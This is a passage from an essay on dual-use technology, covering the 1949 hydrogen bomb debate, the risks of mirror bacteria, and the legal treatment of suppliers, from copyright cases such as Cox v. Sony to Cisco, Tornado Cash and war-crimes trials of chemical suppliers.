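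The need for a test gave opponents of the bomb one advantage. In a minority annex, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed a worldwide pledge not to develop such weapons. They thought it could work without inspectors, because other countries could probably detect a test, or preparations for one, from outside. If a laboratory could have confirmed its design on paper, such a pledge would have been much harder to check.

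### Two arguments against the bomb

In Part III, all eight said they hoped to avoid the development of these weapons and thought an all-out effort would be wrong "at the present moment". The majority wanted the United States to make an unqualified commitment not to develop the Super, while Fermi and Rabi wanted the commitment to depend on the Soviet response.

The majority weighed the bomb's dangers against its benefits. The bomb's destructive power had no inherent limit, so using it would mean deciding "to slaughter a vast number of civilians", and it might become a weapon of genocide. A few explosions might spread dangerous radioactivity around the world. Owning it would turn world opinion against the United States. The majority saw little military gain in building it, since the United States could answer a Soviet attack with comparable effect using its existing atomic bombs. They also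 saw a chance to limit the totality of war by setting an example and not building it.

Fermi and Rabi relied less on weighing. They wrote that no ethics that grants a human being "a certain individuality and dignity" could justify using the weapon, even against residents of an enemy country. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and said that its existence, and even the knowledge of how to make it, endangered humanity.

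Oddly, Fermi and Rabi used the harsher moral language but asked for the weaker commitment. Galison and Bernstein point out that a conditional renunciation implies that the United States would need the bomb if the Soviet Union built one, and that the pair never explained why. One possible defence is that they called it wrong to *initiate* a programme, and starting an arms race may be wrong even if responding to one is not, but this is hard to reconcile with their condemnation of the bomb "in any light".

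Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, told Truman that he could see no moral difference between one Super that scorched 1,000 square miles and 143 atomic bombs that destroyed the same area. Members of the General Advisory Committee had already disagreed on a similar point. Oliver Buckley, the director of Bell Laboratories, saw no difference in kind between a weapon and a much larger one, and Conant answered that there were grades of morality.

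The physicist Lee DuBridge, a member of the majority, replied to both the military and the moral points that December. The area a bomb destroys grows as the two-thirds power of its energy, so a thousand times the energy destroys only a hundred times the area. He thought thirty atomic bombs would be enough for any realistic target. Each Super would also use up enough materials and reactor time to make eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, he estimated that the Super was only two or three times cheaper for each square mile destroyed. On morality, he asked why the country, if its position was already bad, should not make it better rather than worse. He could argue this without showing that atomic bombs were acceptable and the Super was not.

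DuBridge's reply seems good. McMahon had shown that people who accepted mass bombing with atomic weapons had little reason to be especially horrified by the Super, but they could still refuse to go further.

### How the scientists changed their minds

Galison and Bernstein's account, which the table follows, shows that most of the main figures in the debate over the Super changed sides, some more than once. The debate was therefore more than a contest between a conscientious Oppenheimer and a zealous Edward Teller, the physicist who campaigned for the bomb.

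| | During the war | Late 1945 | 1947 to August 1949 | October 1949 to January 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer | For | Against | For, uneasily | Against |
| Fermi | For | Against | For | Against, unless the Soviets went ahead |
| Ernest Lawrence | For | Against | Little involved | For |
| Arthur Compton | For | Against | For | For |
| Teller | For | For | For | For |

Some of the later changes took only days. On 21 October 1949 Oppenheimer wrote to Conant that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", although he feared that the country would come to rely on it. Nine days later he signed the majority annex. According to the diary of David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, Fermi argued on the Saturday of the meeting that one must explore and build the weapon, and that this left open whether to use it. The next day Fermi and Rabi wrote that the mere knowledge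 of how to build it was a danger.

On Saturday, Fermi separated the questions as this view of feasibility recommends. There is no detailed record of why he changed his position overnight. Several people who were there credited Conant's firmness with moving the group, but Fermi may also have been influenced by a weekend spent considering a weapon that nobody could explore without making it.

The dates also suggest that moral objections to the Super did not always depend on technical doubts. Estimates of feasibility rose and fell throughout the decade. In August 1945 Oppenheimer and three colleagues on a government panel called the technical prospects "quite favorable". Within six weeks the same panel advised against the weapon, and Compton wrote on its behalf that they would prefer defeat in war to a victory won through the human disaster that its determined use would cause. At that time,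 they thought the bomb would probably work and that nobody should build it. Galison and Bernstein connect the changes of mind mainly to political events, including the bombing of Hiroshima, the failure of talks on international control and the Soviet test, and less to technical news, at least until 1951.

### "Technically sweet"

After Truman's decision, calculations at Los Alamos made the 1949 design look far less promising. Early in 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a different approach. Meade's history credits Teller with the decisive idea, though many accounts give Ulam a large share. At a meeting in Princeton that spring, the Commission and its advisers agreed on a programme, and the Mike test confirmed the principle the following year. The committee's forecast of success within five years had come true, but with a design its members had not had in mind.

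In December 1953 the Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, and in April 1954 a board held hearings on whether to restore it. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg 2002) reprints much of the testimony, including one of the most quoted remarks in the ethics of technology.

On 13 April, explaining the 1949 report to his own lawyer, Oppenheimer said the members had objected because they "did not like the weapon", not because they thought nobody could make it. A little later he said that, in his judgement, when a thing is "technically sweet, you go ahead and do it" and argue about its use only after the technical success, as had happened with the atomic bomb. He found it hard to imagine that the report's tone would have been the same if the members had known in late 1949 what they knew by early 1951.

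Oppenheimer made his "technically sweet" remark while explaining why a committee that had opposed the hydrogen bomb might not have opposed it after the new design. People often quote the remark as his creed, but he didn't say whether this was a good way to behave, and he expected some colleagues to disagree with him about the report.

On 16 April, under questioning by the board's side, he was more specific. He called the 1949 programme "a tortured thing" that arguably did not make much technical sense, so it was also possible to argue that one did not want the bomb even if one could have it. The 1951 programme, he said, was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that", which left only the military, political and humane problems of what to do with the bomb once they had it. His earlier statement was mostly a general observation about how technical people proceed. Here he was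 claiming that, in this particular case, technical weakness had left room for the moral objection until technical success removed it.

Oppenheimer's account of what the committee had opposed also changed under questioning. In his written statement of March 1954, he said it had opposed a "crash program". In an exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, the board's counsel, Roger Robb, reminded him that the majority annex said a super bomb should never be produced. Asked whether the annex opposed only a crash program, Oppenheimer conceded that it "opposed the program".

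The report gives little support to the idea that the moral objection rested on technical doubt. It put the odds of success at better than even and objected most strongly to what would happen if the bomb worked. A weapon that is wrong because it kills whole populations is just as wrong when someone finds an easier way to make it.

But the majority also made an argument about whether restraint could keep the weapon out of Soviet hands, and this one did depend on how hard the bomb was to build. In 1954 Oppenheimer said that if the committee had had his later technical knowledge, it would have found keeping the bomb from the Soviets "almost hopeless" and should have recommended going "full steam" ahead. New technical information can reasonably change a judgement of that kind, but it could not so easily have changed the position of Fermi and Rabi, if they meant what they wrote.

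There are two reasons to be cautious about the testimony. Oppenheimer was defending his loyalty before a board that could end his government career, so he had a reason to present his opposition as less than absolute. He was also saying what eight people would have thought in circumstances that never arose. His description of what happened after Truman's order is more reliable because it concerned the committee's actual work. He said its members never again mentioned the moral and political issues in the two annexes, and turned to how to get on with the job.

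### Teller's division of labour

Teller thought that scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb on moral grounds had mistaken their role. In "Back to the Laboratories", a March 1950 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he wrote that scientists are not responsible for the laws of nature, and that their job is to find out how those laws work and how they can serve human purposes. He held that the American people and their elected representatives should decide whether to build the bomb and whether to use it.

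Teller had held something like this view for years. In July 1945 he told the physicist Leo Szilard, who was circulating a petition about the atomic bomb, that scientists had no special claim to a say in its use just because they happened to have worked it out. That October he wrote to Fermi that if the Super was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it". He argued that international control would have a sounder basis if everyone knew the full extent of the problem.

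Opponents of the bomb should take seriously the democratic argument for investigating feasibility. Nobody had elected the committee, and if a few physicists decline to find out what is possible because they dislike the likely answer, they make a choice for millions of people who may not know there was one.

Work to settle whether a weapon is feasible can produce the weapon before the government decides whether to build it. In an open letter of October 1949, Teller wrote that the country must either develop the Super as soon as possible or be able to say with reasonable confidence that it was not feasible. The same programme of work would serve both purposes. By the time scientists had finished their part of Teller's division of labour, the government would have had a tested bomb, a trained workforce and a rival who knew that the bomb worked. It could still have declined to build more.

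Philip Morrison, another physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project, wanted the government to decide earlier. In March 1946 he wrote that people should not avoid the question of technical feasibility, but that it would be "very bad policy" to begin such work without a sharp decision at the highest level. He and Teller agreed about who should decide, but disagreed about whether the decision should come before the work that would establish feasibility. Where that work amounts to building the device, the government can decide whether to build it only if it decides first, as Morrison proposed.

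The decision of January 1950 also did not look much like the one Teller described. Truman had forbidden government employees and advisers to discuss the bomb publicly, and Arthur Compton, who favoured building it, had called for a full public debate. A poll taken around the time of the announcement found 73 per cent in favour and 18 per cent against, yet about half of respondents would have preferred to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first. To his credit, Teller also disliked the secrecy. He had also lobbied for the weapon in Washington, which was his right as a citizen but went well beyond finding out what was physically possible.

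Scientists also had to decide whether to investigate feasibility themselves. In *Should the hydrogen bomb be built?*, an interview recorded in 1996, Teller recalled trying to recruit Fermi for Los Alamos. Fermi said that he hoped the bomb would not work, that everybody, including the Soviets, would be happier if it did not, and that he would not work on it himself. He did not try to stop Teller, though, and said Teller could try it.

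This is Teller's memory of a conversation nearly half a century earlier. If it is accurate, the refusal did not last, because Fermi worked with Ulam on calculations about the 1949 design in 1950 and took part in the Princeton meeting in 1951. His hope is still a useful example of how one person can separate the questions, because he wanted the answer to be no and there is no sign that he let this affect his calculations. In 1947 he had suggested that the research needed someone with Teller's ability but "a high degree of pessimism", apparently because he feared that enthusiasm would bias the result.

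### A case with benefits on the other side

The hydrogen bomb is an imperfect guide to dual-use technology, because the committee thought it had only military uses. Its members wanted the public statement to say that there were "no known or foreseen nonmilitary applications". That judgement may have been hasty, since a 1946 conference on the Super had discussed possible peacetime uses. From 1957 the United States also spent two decades studying nuclear explosions for digging harbours and releasing natural gas, with few useful results. But in 1949 nobody had to tell patients or farmers that they would lose something if the work stopped.

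Mirror-image bacteria raise the same problem about feasibility, and they come much closer to having benefits. Many of the molecules of life have two possible mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known organisms use the same form of DNA, for example. A mirror bacterium would be a cell built from the opposite forms. Scientists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise it and that the predators which keep ordinary bacteria in check could not eat it. If so, it might spread through people, animals, plants and ecosystems.

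In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror life in *Science*. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a commentary published alongside it, explains that some researchers had been working towards mirror life and, like most scientists who had considered the question, had expected it to be harmless because it would interact so little with ordinary life. After discussing it in more depth, many of them signed the warning, which advised against creating mirror bacteria even as an experiment under the tightest containment and asked funders not to pay for such work.

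The scientists who warned against mirror bacteria did not say that making them was impossible. Some of them wrote in Think Global Health that mirror life should not exist "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to make it. It also raises a new version of the 1949 question, namely how anyone could show that an organism is safe without making it. Researchers can learn a good deal from components that cannot reproduce, such as by studying how immune systems respond to mirror molecules. If that is not enough, the condition will work as a permanent ban.

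Demonstrating feasibility is more dangerous here than it was in the Mike bomb test at Eniwetok, a Pacific atoll, because a working bacterium reproduces, while another explosion requires another bomb. The signatories also found it hard to imagine how anyone could stop a sufficiently motivated person from using the technology if it became feasible.

Most of the hoped-for benefits come from mirror molecules. ORF Middle East lists drug development and the breakdown of plastics among the promising uses. Mirror drugs could last longer in the body because the enzymes that break down ordinary molecules tend not to recognise them. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) therefore distinguishes synthetic mirror molecules, which may carry some risk but are not a focus of concern, from organisms that can copy themselves. The physics of the Super did not allow the 1949 committee to make a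 similar division between a useful part and a dangerous one.

The main disagreement is over how far short of a mirror organism research should stop. According to ECOticias, many researchers accept that creating one would be dangerous but argue about limits on basic work that could support drugs, diagnostics or safer manufacturing. Some scientists would draw the line at one particular component of the cell, well before anything is alive. An earlier line gives up more useful research but leaves a longer and more expensive path for anyone who ignores it. BBC Science Focus reports estimates that mirror life is still 10 to 30 years away, so rules made now may restrict the wrong things. But nobody has yet built a company or a career on mirror bacteria, so people would give up less by refusing to make them now than they would later.

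No mirror organism exists in 2026, and no research group is known to be trying to make one, although the European Union, the United States and China have all funded projects, some as recently as 2019. The restraint is mostly voluntary. Two American funders, Renaissance Philanthropy and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, have ruled out paying for attempts to make a mirror organism. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* quotes biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady as disappointed that one did not follow immediately. Britain's main public research funder has added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse.

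The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments as steps towards stronger government action. It noted that regulating the technologies that would make mirror bacteria possible would first require more discussion of which ones to control. At the end of 2025 the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit set up to address these risks, warned that other kinds of biological research might inadvertently help make mirror life possible. A laboratory could therefore help to establish that mirror bacteria are feasible while studying something else.

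## How does the law decide whether a dual-use technology may be built or supplied?

Scientists who hold back from making mirror bacteria do so mostly by choice. Governments can also control a dual-use technology through four main legal tools. They can ban work done for a forbidden purpose, require exporters to apply for a licence, review new weapons before their own forces adopt them, and hold people liable for helping someone else do wrong. The first three apply before anyone is harmed, while liability usually comes afterwards. Ordinary companies have the most reason to worry about liability, because a supplier who needed no permission to sell a product may still be sued or imprisoned over what a customer did with it.

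### Bans defined by purpose

Hospitals study dangerous microbes and waterworks use toxic chemicals, so the Biological Weapons Convention (1972) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) define what they ban mainly by its purpose. States that join the biological convention agree never to develop, produce or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Under the chemical convention, any toxic chemical is a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A waterworks may lawfully hold a tank of chlorine, but the same tank becomes a chemical weapon if a militia acquires it to gas a village. Both conventions also ban equipment designed to spread the forbidden agents.

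Because these bans do not depend on a list of substances, they cover chemicals not yet invented. But purposes are hard to detect. The biological convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which had joined it, ran a vast weapons programme for years, partly through an organisation that claimed to do civilian work. A ban defined by purpose also leaves out unintended dangers. A laboratory that made a mirror bacterium to learn about the origin of life would have a peaceful purpose, so the convention would probably not forbid the experiment, however much harm it might cause.

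### Export licences

Export law starts with the item. The European Union's Regulation 2021/821, which might well cover the rescue company's navigation unit, works mainly from a list of technical specifications. Such a list is predictable but crude, because it can restrict an item regardless of what the buyer wants it for. For years, the United States listed strong encryption software as a munition, even when a customer abroad only wanted to protect private messages.

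The regulation therefore adds rules that depend on what the company or the authorities know about the customer's plans. Suppose the company makes a cheaper unit that is slightly too inaccurate to be on the list. The company still needs a licence for it if the authorities say that a customer may want the unit for weapons of mass destruction, or for military equipment in a country under an arms embargo. If the company becomes aware of such a plan, it must tell the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. A similar rule, added in 2021, covers unlisted equipment specially designed for covert surveillance of people's data and communications, if the customer may intend to use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights.

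A duty that depends on awareness can reward an exporter for not asking questions. The surveillance rule helps a little by referring to what exporters find through their own due diligence, but a company that barely investigates will learn very little.

### Reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions requires a government that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article places no such duty on the government's suppliers. Reviewers consider, for example, whether soldiers can aim the weapon at a military target and whether it causes needless suffering. According to the Red Cross commentary on the protocol, reviewers should judge the weapon by its normal expected use, since a soldier can misuse almost any weapon.

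The rescue service can buy the navigation unit without such a review, but an army that wants to guide explosives with it should carry one out. The unit would probably pass, because attackers have to distinguish soldiers from civilians and a drone accurate to two metres makes that easier. The accuracy that worried the programmer would therefore count in the weapon's favour. Reviewers have no duty to publish their findings, and only a minority of governments have disclosed that they carry out reviews. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it reviews weapons under its own policy.

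### Video recorders and file sharing

None of these rules determine whether the company owes anything when a customer flies the unit through somebody's window. Secondary liability is legal responsibility for another person's wrong. American copyright law has one of the clearest tests of it for dual-use products, because new ways of copying keep leading to lawsuits against whoever sold the equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) uses "dual-use" for a device that people can use to infringe copyright and for other purposes.

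The Copyright Act does not specify when one person is liable for another's copying, so judges developed the rules. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), film companies sued the maker of the Betamax, an early home video recorder. Buyers could use it to make pirated copies for sale, but most recorded programmes to watch later. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five to four. The majority considered home recording for later viewing a fair use, and some owners of programmes, including professional sports leagues, did not object to it.

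The majority borrowed a principle from patent law that selling an ordinary article of commerce does not make the seller an infringer just because some buyers use it to infringe a patent. A seller is protected if the product is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". This test is generous to sellers because the product only has to be capable of such uses, so a court does not have to find that most buyers obey the law.

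In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), two companies gave away software that let people copy files directly from each other's computers. A statistician working for the film studios found that nearly 90 per cent of the files available on one network were copyrighted works. The companies relied on Sony's victory because the software also had lawful uses, and the lower courts agreed. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It said the Sony rule limits what a court may infer from a product's design and sale, but does not require judges to ignore other evidence of the seller's intent. The companies had advertised to former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that had lost its own copyright case. They had not tried to filter out copyrighted files, and their advertising income grew with use of the software. The Court added that a failure to prevent infringement would not have been enough by itself to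 make them liable.

Six of the nine justices also discussed whether the software would have passed the Sony test if the companies had never encouraged infringement. Stephen Breyer, writing for three, thought it would, because about 10 per cent of the files seemed to be lawful, close to the roughly 9 per cent of Betamax recordings that copyright owners had authorised. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the other three, found the evidence of lawful use too weak. No court has since settled how much lawful use is "substantial".

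### Knowing is not enough

Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Over about two years, a firm working for Sony Music and other record companies sent Cox 163,148 notices about internet addresses from which someone had apparently shared music illegally. Cox warned and suspended subscribers, and its policy was to consider ending their service after thirteen notices. In the period covered by the lawsuit, it cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. The record companies also pointed to statements by employees who seemed more interested in keeping revenue than in acting on the notices. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 per cent of the infringement identified to it. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion, about $100,000 for each of the 10,017 works in the lawsuit.

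The US Supreme Court threw out that verdict on 25 March 2026 in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of them that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to use the service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement or tailored the service to it. Inducement means actively encouraging infringement through specific acts, such as advertising. A service is tailored to infringement if it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

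Cox had done neither, and knowing about the infringement was not enough to make it liable. The appeals court had held that a supplier is liable if it provides a product knowing the recipient will use it to infringe. Thomas answered that the Court had rejected liability for mere knowledge as early as 1911, in a case about a film company. The company lost only because it had advertised its films for the infringing use.

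If a similar rule applied to the drone company, it would be liable if its brochure showed a drone hitting a bedroom window or if it sold a version useful only for attacks. It would not be liable for continuing to sell to the public after the police warned it by letter that some customers had committed murder.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win because the record companies could not prove that it intended to help anyone infringe, but she thought the majority was wrong to recognise only two ways of proving intent. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, a provider could sell a connection without risking liability to a customer who explained that the other company in town had cut him off after years of piracy. In 1998 Congress had offered internet providers protection from liability if they adopted a reasonable policy for dropping repeat infringers.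 Sotomayor argued that providers now had little reason to adopt one. Thomas replied that the 1998 law had only added a defence and did not make anyone liable.

Sotomayor preferred the older law of aiding and abetting, which also requires intent but lets courts infer it from sufficiently specific knowledge. In her example, someone who gives away a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody may be liable, even if they did not want anyone to be shot. Courts are less willing to infer intent from general knowledge. In 2025 the Court rejected Mexico's claim that American gun manufacturers had helped criminals obtain weapons. There was little doubt that the manufacturers knew some dealers were selling guns illegally, but Mexico had not identified particular criminal sales that the manufacturers helped with. In 2023 the Court had likewise rejected a claim that social media companies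 aided a terrorist attack by failing to remove enough of the Islamic State's posts. The companies had not given those posts special treatment.

The two approaches give the same answer for a company that sells to thousands of strangers and knows that a few will misuse the product, but they may differ once the company knows which customer plans to misuse it and how.

### Why a lawful use protects the supplier

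A substantial lawful use protects the supplier partly because the sale alone then doesn't show that the supplier intended infringement. If a device is good only for infringing, the seller must have expected buyers to infringe, and a court can reasonably infer that the seller intended it. Selling a video recorder doesn't support that inference, because the sale is at least as consistent with an intention to help people watch the news after work as with an intention to help pirates.

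The rule also protects people who are not in court. Thousands of families would have lost a useful machine if the film studios had been able to stop the sale of the Betamax. Even action against particular accounts can harm innocent people. Cox could tell which subscriber's connection had carried a pirated song, but not who had been using it. A household, coffee shop or student dormitory may share one connection, so a provider that cuts off one infringer may cut off everyone else who uses it.

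Large penalties make this worse. The law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes, even if the owner lost only a few dollars. A cautious provider would probably disconnect people on weak evidence, or stop serving the places most likely to attract complaints.

Copyright also raises a worry about monopoly. Copyright gives a studio control over its films, and the Sony majority did not want to extend that control to unrelated businesses such as selling electrical goods. This worry does not apply to drones, because the victims of an attack do not gain a monopoly by suing.

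None of these reasons involves weighing a product's benefits against its harms. A navigation unit that saved forty climbers a year and helped attackers kill four hundred people would still have a substantial lawful use. Ignoring that balance may be tolerable in copyright, where the loss is mostly money and the owners can at least sue some of the people who copied their work. It is harder to accept with weapons, when the harm is death and the attackers are abroad or unknown. It is therefore a mistake to treat the test as a general principle that suppliers are innocent whenever their products have good uses.

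The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could change the rule by defining what counts as intent or as contributing to infringement, as it has partly done for patents. Until it does, the decision will also make it harder to sue online marketplaces and makers of generative AI over copying by their users.

### Cisco and the Golden Shield

Three months after ruling for Cox, the Court decided a case in which the alleged conduct was much closer to inducement and tailoring. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win* reports that 12 Chinese nationals and one American citizen had sued the network equipment company Cisco over the persecution of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999. They said Cisco had helped create the Golden Shield, a surveillance system that officials used to find, arrest and torture believers.

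Sotomayor summarised their complaint in her dissent in the US Supreme Court case *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). According to the complaint, Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build the system, so the Communist Party invited American companies to submit proposals. Cisco's senior executives met Chinese leaders and expressed support for the campaign against Falun Gong, and the company promised in its marketing materials in China to tailor the equipment to the Party's aims. Engineers in the United States then designed a system that identified individual believers from patterns of internet activity. Interrogators allegedly used information from the system, including details about believers' families, to force believers to renounce their faith.

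Cisco denies wrongdoing and says it does not customise products to facilitate repression. No court has decided who is right. The plaintiffs sued in 2011, a trial judge dismissed the case in 2014, and an appeals court revived it in 2023. After fifteen years, it had still not reached trial. When judges decide whether to dismiss a case at such an early stage, they assume the allegations are true and consider only whether the law would give the plaintiffs a claim.

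The plaintiffs relied on two statutes. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets federal courts hear lawsuits by foreigners over wrongs "committed in violation of the law of nations", but it does not list those wrongs. In 2004 the Supreme Court had left judges a little room to recognise new kinds of claim under it. The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 is more specific and allows a victim to sue an individual who "subjects" someone to torture. The American plaintiff used it to sue two Cisco executives.

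On 23 June 2026 the Court ruled for Cisco, by 6 to 3 on the Alien Tort Statute and 8 to 1 on the torture statute (Minnesota Lawyer, 2026). Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that courts may not create new claims for violations of international norms. Such cases usually require a judge to examine a foreign government's conduct, which could damage foreign relations, and Barrett thought Congress should decide whether to take that risk. The majority left in place three kinds of claim familiar in the eighteenth century, for piracy, attacks on the rights of ambassadors and violations of safe conduct. Because torture and forced labour are not among them, the plaintiffs could not use the Alien Tort Statute to sue Cisco for aiding either.

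On the torture statute, the majority reasoned that Congress knows how to create liability for aiding and abetting and did not mention it in this statute. Justices Kagan and Jackson agreed with the result but did not think a statute has to contain those exact words to create such liability. Justice Sotomayor thought the statute's word "subjects" was broad enough to cover aiding and abetting. She wrote that a company that sets up a torture chamber with all the necessary tools has subjected people to torture even if somebody else uses the tools.

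All three dissenters on the Alien Tort Statute thought the 2004 decision allowed the lawsuit to continue. They argued that Congress in 1789 had expected the statute to have an immediate effect, and that American officials in the 1790s had assumed foreigners could use it to sue over wrongs besides the three on the majority's list. They also doubted this lawsuit would harm relations with China, because Congress and several administrations had already condemned the persecution of Falun Gong, and China had not filed an objection, though it had in an earlier case. Lawsuits under the statute had not overwhelmed the courts either. Between 1789 and 2022, people filed only about 300, and 52 succeeded.

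The Supreme Court found that the plaintiffs had no right to sue, so it could leave open what a supplier must know or intend to be liable. The appeals court had held that international law makes a supplier liable for knowingly giving substantial help to the wrongdoer. The majority had a reasonable case that elected politicians should set foreign policy, but that is a separate question from whether Cisco behaved well. The Court did not find that the alleged conduct never happened, or that it would have been acceptable.

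In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, a critic who had supported the plaintiffs complains that the justices could have sent the case back for lower courts to examine the evidence. The complaint seems fair, but the title overstates the ruling's effect, since the ruling closed off one way for victims to obtain compensation and left export controls and criminal law in place.

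The two decisions of 2026 look strange together. A company that advertises a service for copying songs can owe damages to record companies. But under the two statutes in the Cisco case, people who say a company advertised and customised a system for catching them could not sue it for helping their torturers, even if all their allegations were true. Much depends on which victims Congress has given a right to sue, and how clearly.

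### Writing code and running a service

Software raises a further difficulty because a program can keep working without any further action by the programmer who released it. Roman Storm helped to create Tornado Cash, a "mixer" for cryptocurrency. Anyone can follow payments on a public ledger such as Ethereum's, so a person who learns your address may be able to see your savings. A mixer hides the link between the address that deposits money and the address that withdraws it. Users pay equal amounts into a shared pool and later withdraw the money to a new address, using a cryptographic proof that they made one of the deposits without revealing which. This helps people who want to donate privately to a controversial cause, but it also helps thieves, including hackers working for North Korea. American prosecutors alleged that criminals had used the service to launder more than $1 billion.

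Storm went on trial in New York in July 2025. According to the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group for decentralised finance, the two sides gave competing accounts of the technology and the developers' motives. In August the jury convicted him of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. DL News' *Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal* reports that the jurors could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and evade sanctions.

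The defence could point out that Storm never held customers' money. In 2020 the developers had also given up their power to change the programs that ran the pools, so they could not have stopped a withdrawal by the time of the largest thefts. A federal appeals court had relied on a similar point in 2024, when it ruled that the Treasury could not sanction these unchangeable programs as though they were somebody's property. Prosecutors emphasised that Storm and his partners still maintained a website that made the pools easy to use, promoted the service and stood to profit as it grew.

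At an April 2026 hearing on Storm's request for an acquittal, Judge Katherine Polk Failla asked prosecutors whether merely creating Tornado Cash was a crime, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. Prosecutor Ben Arad said it was not, but suggested that maintaining it could be. Failla told him he had been better off before he started talking, though she warned both sides not to read too much into her questions.

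The prosecutor's distinction has some merit. A programmer who publishes code makes one decision, perhaps before anyone has misused it, while someone who runs a service keeps deciding to continue and learns more about its users over time. But the line is blurry, because fixing a bug in published code is also maintenance, and a dangerous flaw in a mixer would hurt honest users first. A court that treated all maintenance as participation in crime would encourage programmers to abandon their software after releasing it.

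Storm's lawyers also relied on Cox, arguing that knowing about misuse does not prove criminal intent. Prosecutors rejected the comparison, and they have a good point about the charge on which the jury convicted him. Cox concerned a rule that judges had made for copyright, while Congress has written its own definitions of crimes. Knowledge matters a great deal to that charge, because the government relied at trial on the part of the money transmitting law that covers moving funds the defendant knows come from crime or will promote it. The argument from Cox looks more promising on the two undecided charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to break sanctions, because someone can know that criminals use a service without agreeing to help them.

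The result may also differ by country. In May 2024, a Dutch court convicted another Tornado Cash developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He appealed. In the United States, prosecutors asked to retry Storm on the undecided charges. On 25 August 2026, Failla moved the retrial to 26 April 2027 while Storm's request for an acquittal was still unresolved, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

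### Suppliers convicted of war crimes

Criminal courts have convicted suppliers of ordinary commercial products for what their customers did with them, even though those products had lawful uses. One was Bruno Tesch, who owned a pest control company in Hamburg that distributed Zyklon B, a cyanide-based pesticide. Fumigators used it to kill insects in ships and warehouses, and the SS used it to kill lice in concentration camps. The SS also used it to murder people in gas chambers at Auschwitz and elsewhere.

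A British military court tried Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and a technician, Joachim Drosihn, in March 1946. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, told its members that they had to be sure of three facts: that the SS had killed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that Tesch's company had supplied it, and that the accused knew it was being supplied to kill human beings. There was little dispute about the killings or the supply, so the trial was mainly about what the accused knew. A former bookkeeper testified to having read a travel report in which Tesch described advising officials to kill people with the gas. Tesch denied knowing about the murders. The court convicted him and Weinbacher, and both were hanged at Hamelin prison by the end of May. It acquitted Drosihn, a subordinate with no apparent power over the sales.

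British military courts did not give detailed reasons, so the best guide to the standard is the judge advocate's advice. Under that advice, the prosecution did not have to prove that Tesch wanted anyone to die. A supplier who cared only about money would have been just as guilty if he knew the gas was being used to kill people. Two years later an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted three executives of the chemical company IG Farben on a similar charge. They had sat on the supervisory body of the firm that controlled the production of Zyklon B, but the judges were not persuaded that they had significant knowledge of how the SS was using it.

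The Dutch trader Frans van Anraat sold Iraq more than 1,000 tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. Textile manufacturers use this chemical in dyeing, but a single chemical reaction can turn it into mustard gas. Saddam Hussein's forces used mustard gas against Iranian soldiers and against civilians, including Kurds in the town of Halabja in 1988. Van Anraat said he had believed the chemical was for textiles. In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years. An appeals court increased this to 17 years in 2007, and the Dutch Supreme Court cut the sentence by six months in 2009 because the proceedings had lasted so long.

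Under Dutch law, a person also intends a result if they consciously accept a considerable chance that it will happen. The courts found that van Anraat knew his chemical was going into mustard gas and had accepted the chance that Iraq would use the gas in its wars. The prosecution did not have to show that he knew about particular attacks in advance. But both the trial court and the appeals court acquitted him of complicity in genocide, because the evidence did not show that he knew of any plan to destroy the Kurds as a people. The knowledge required of a supplier can therefore depend on the crime as well as on the product.

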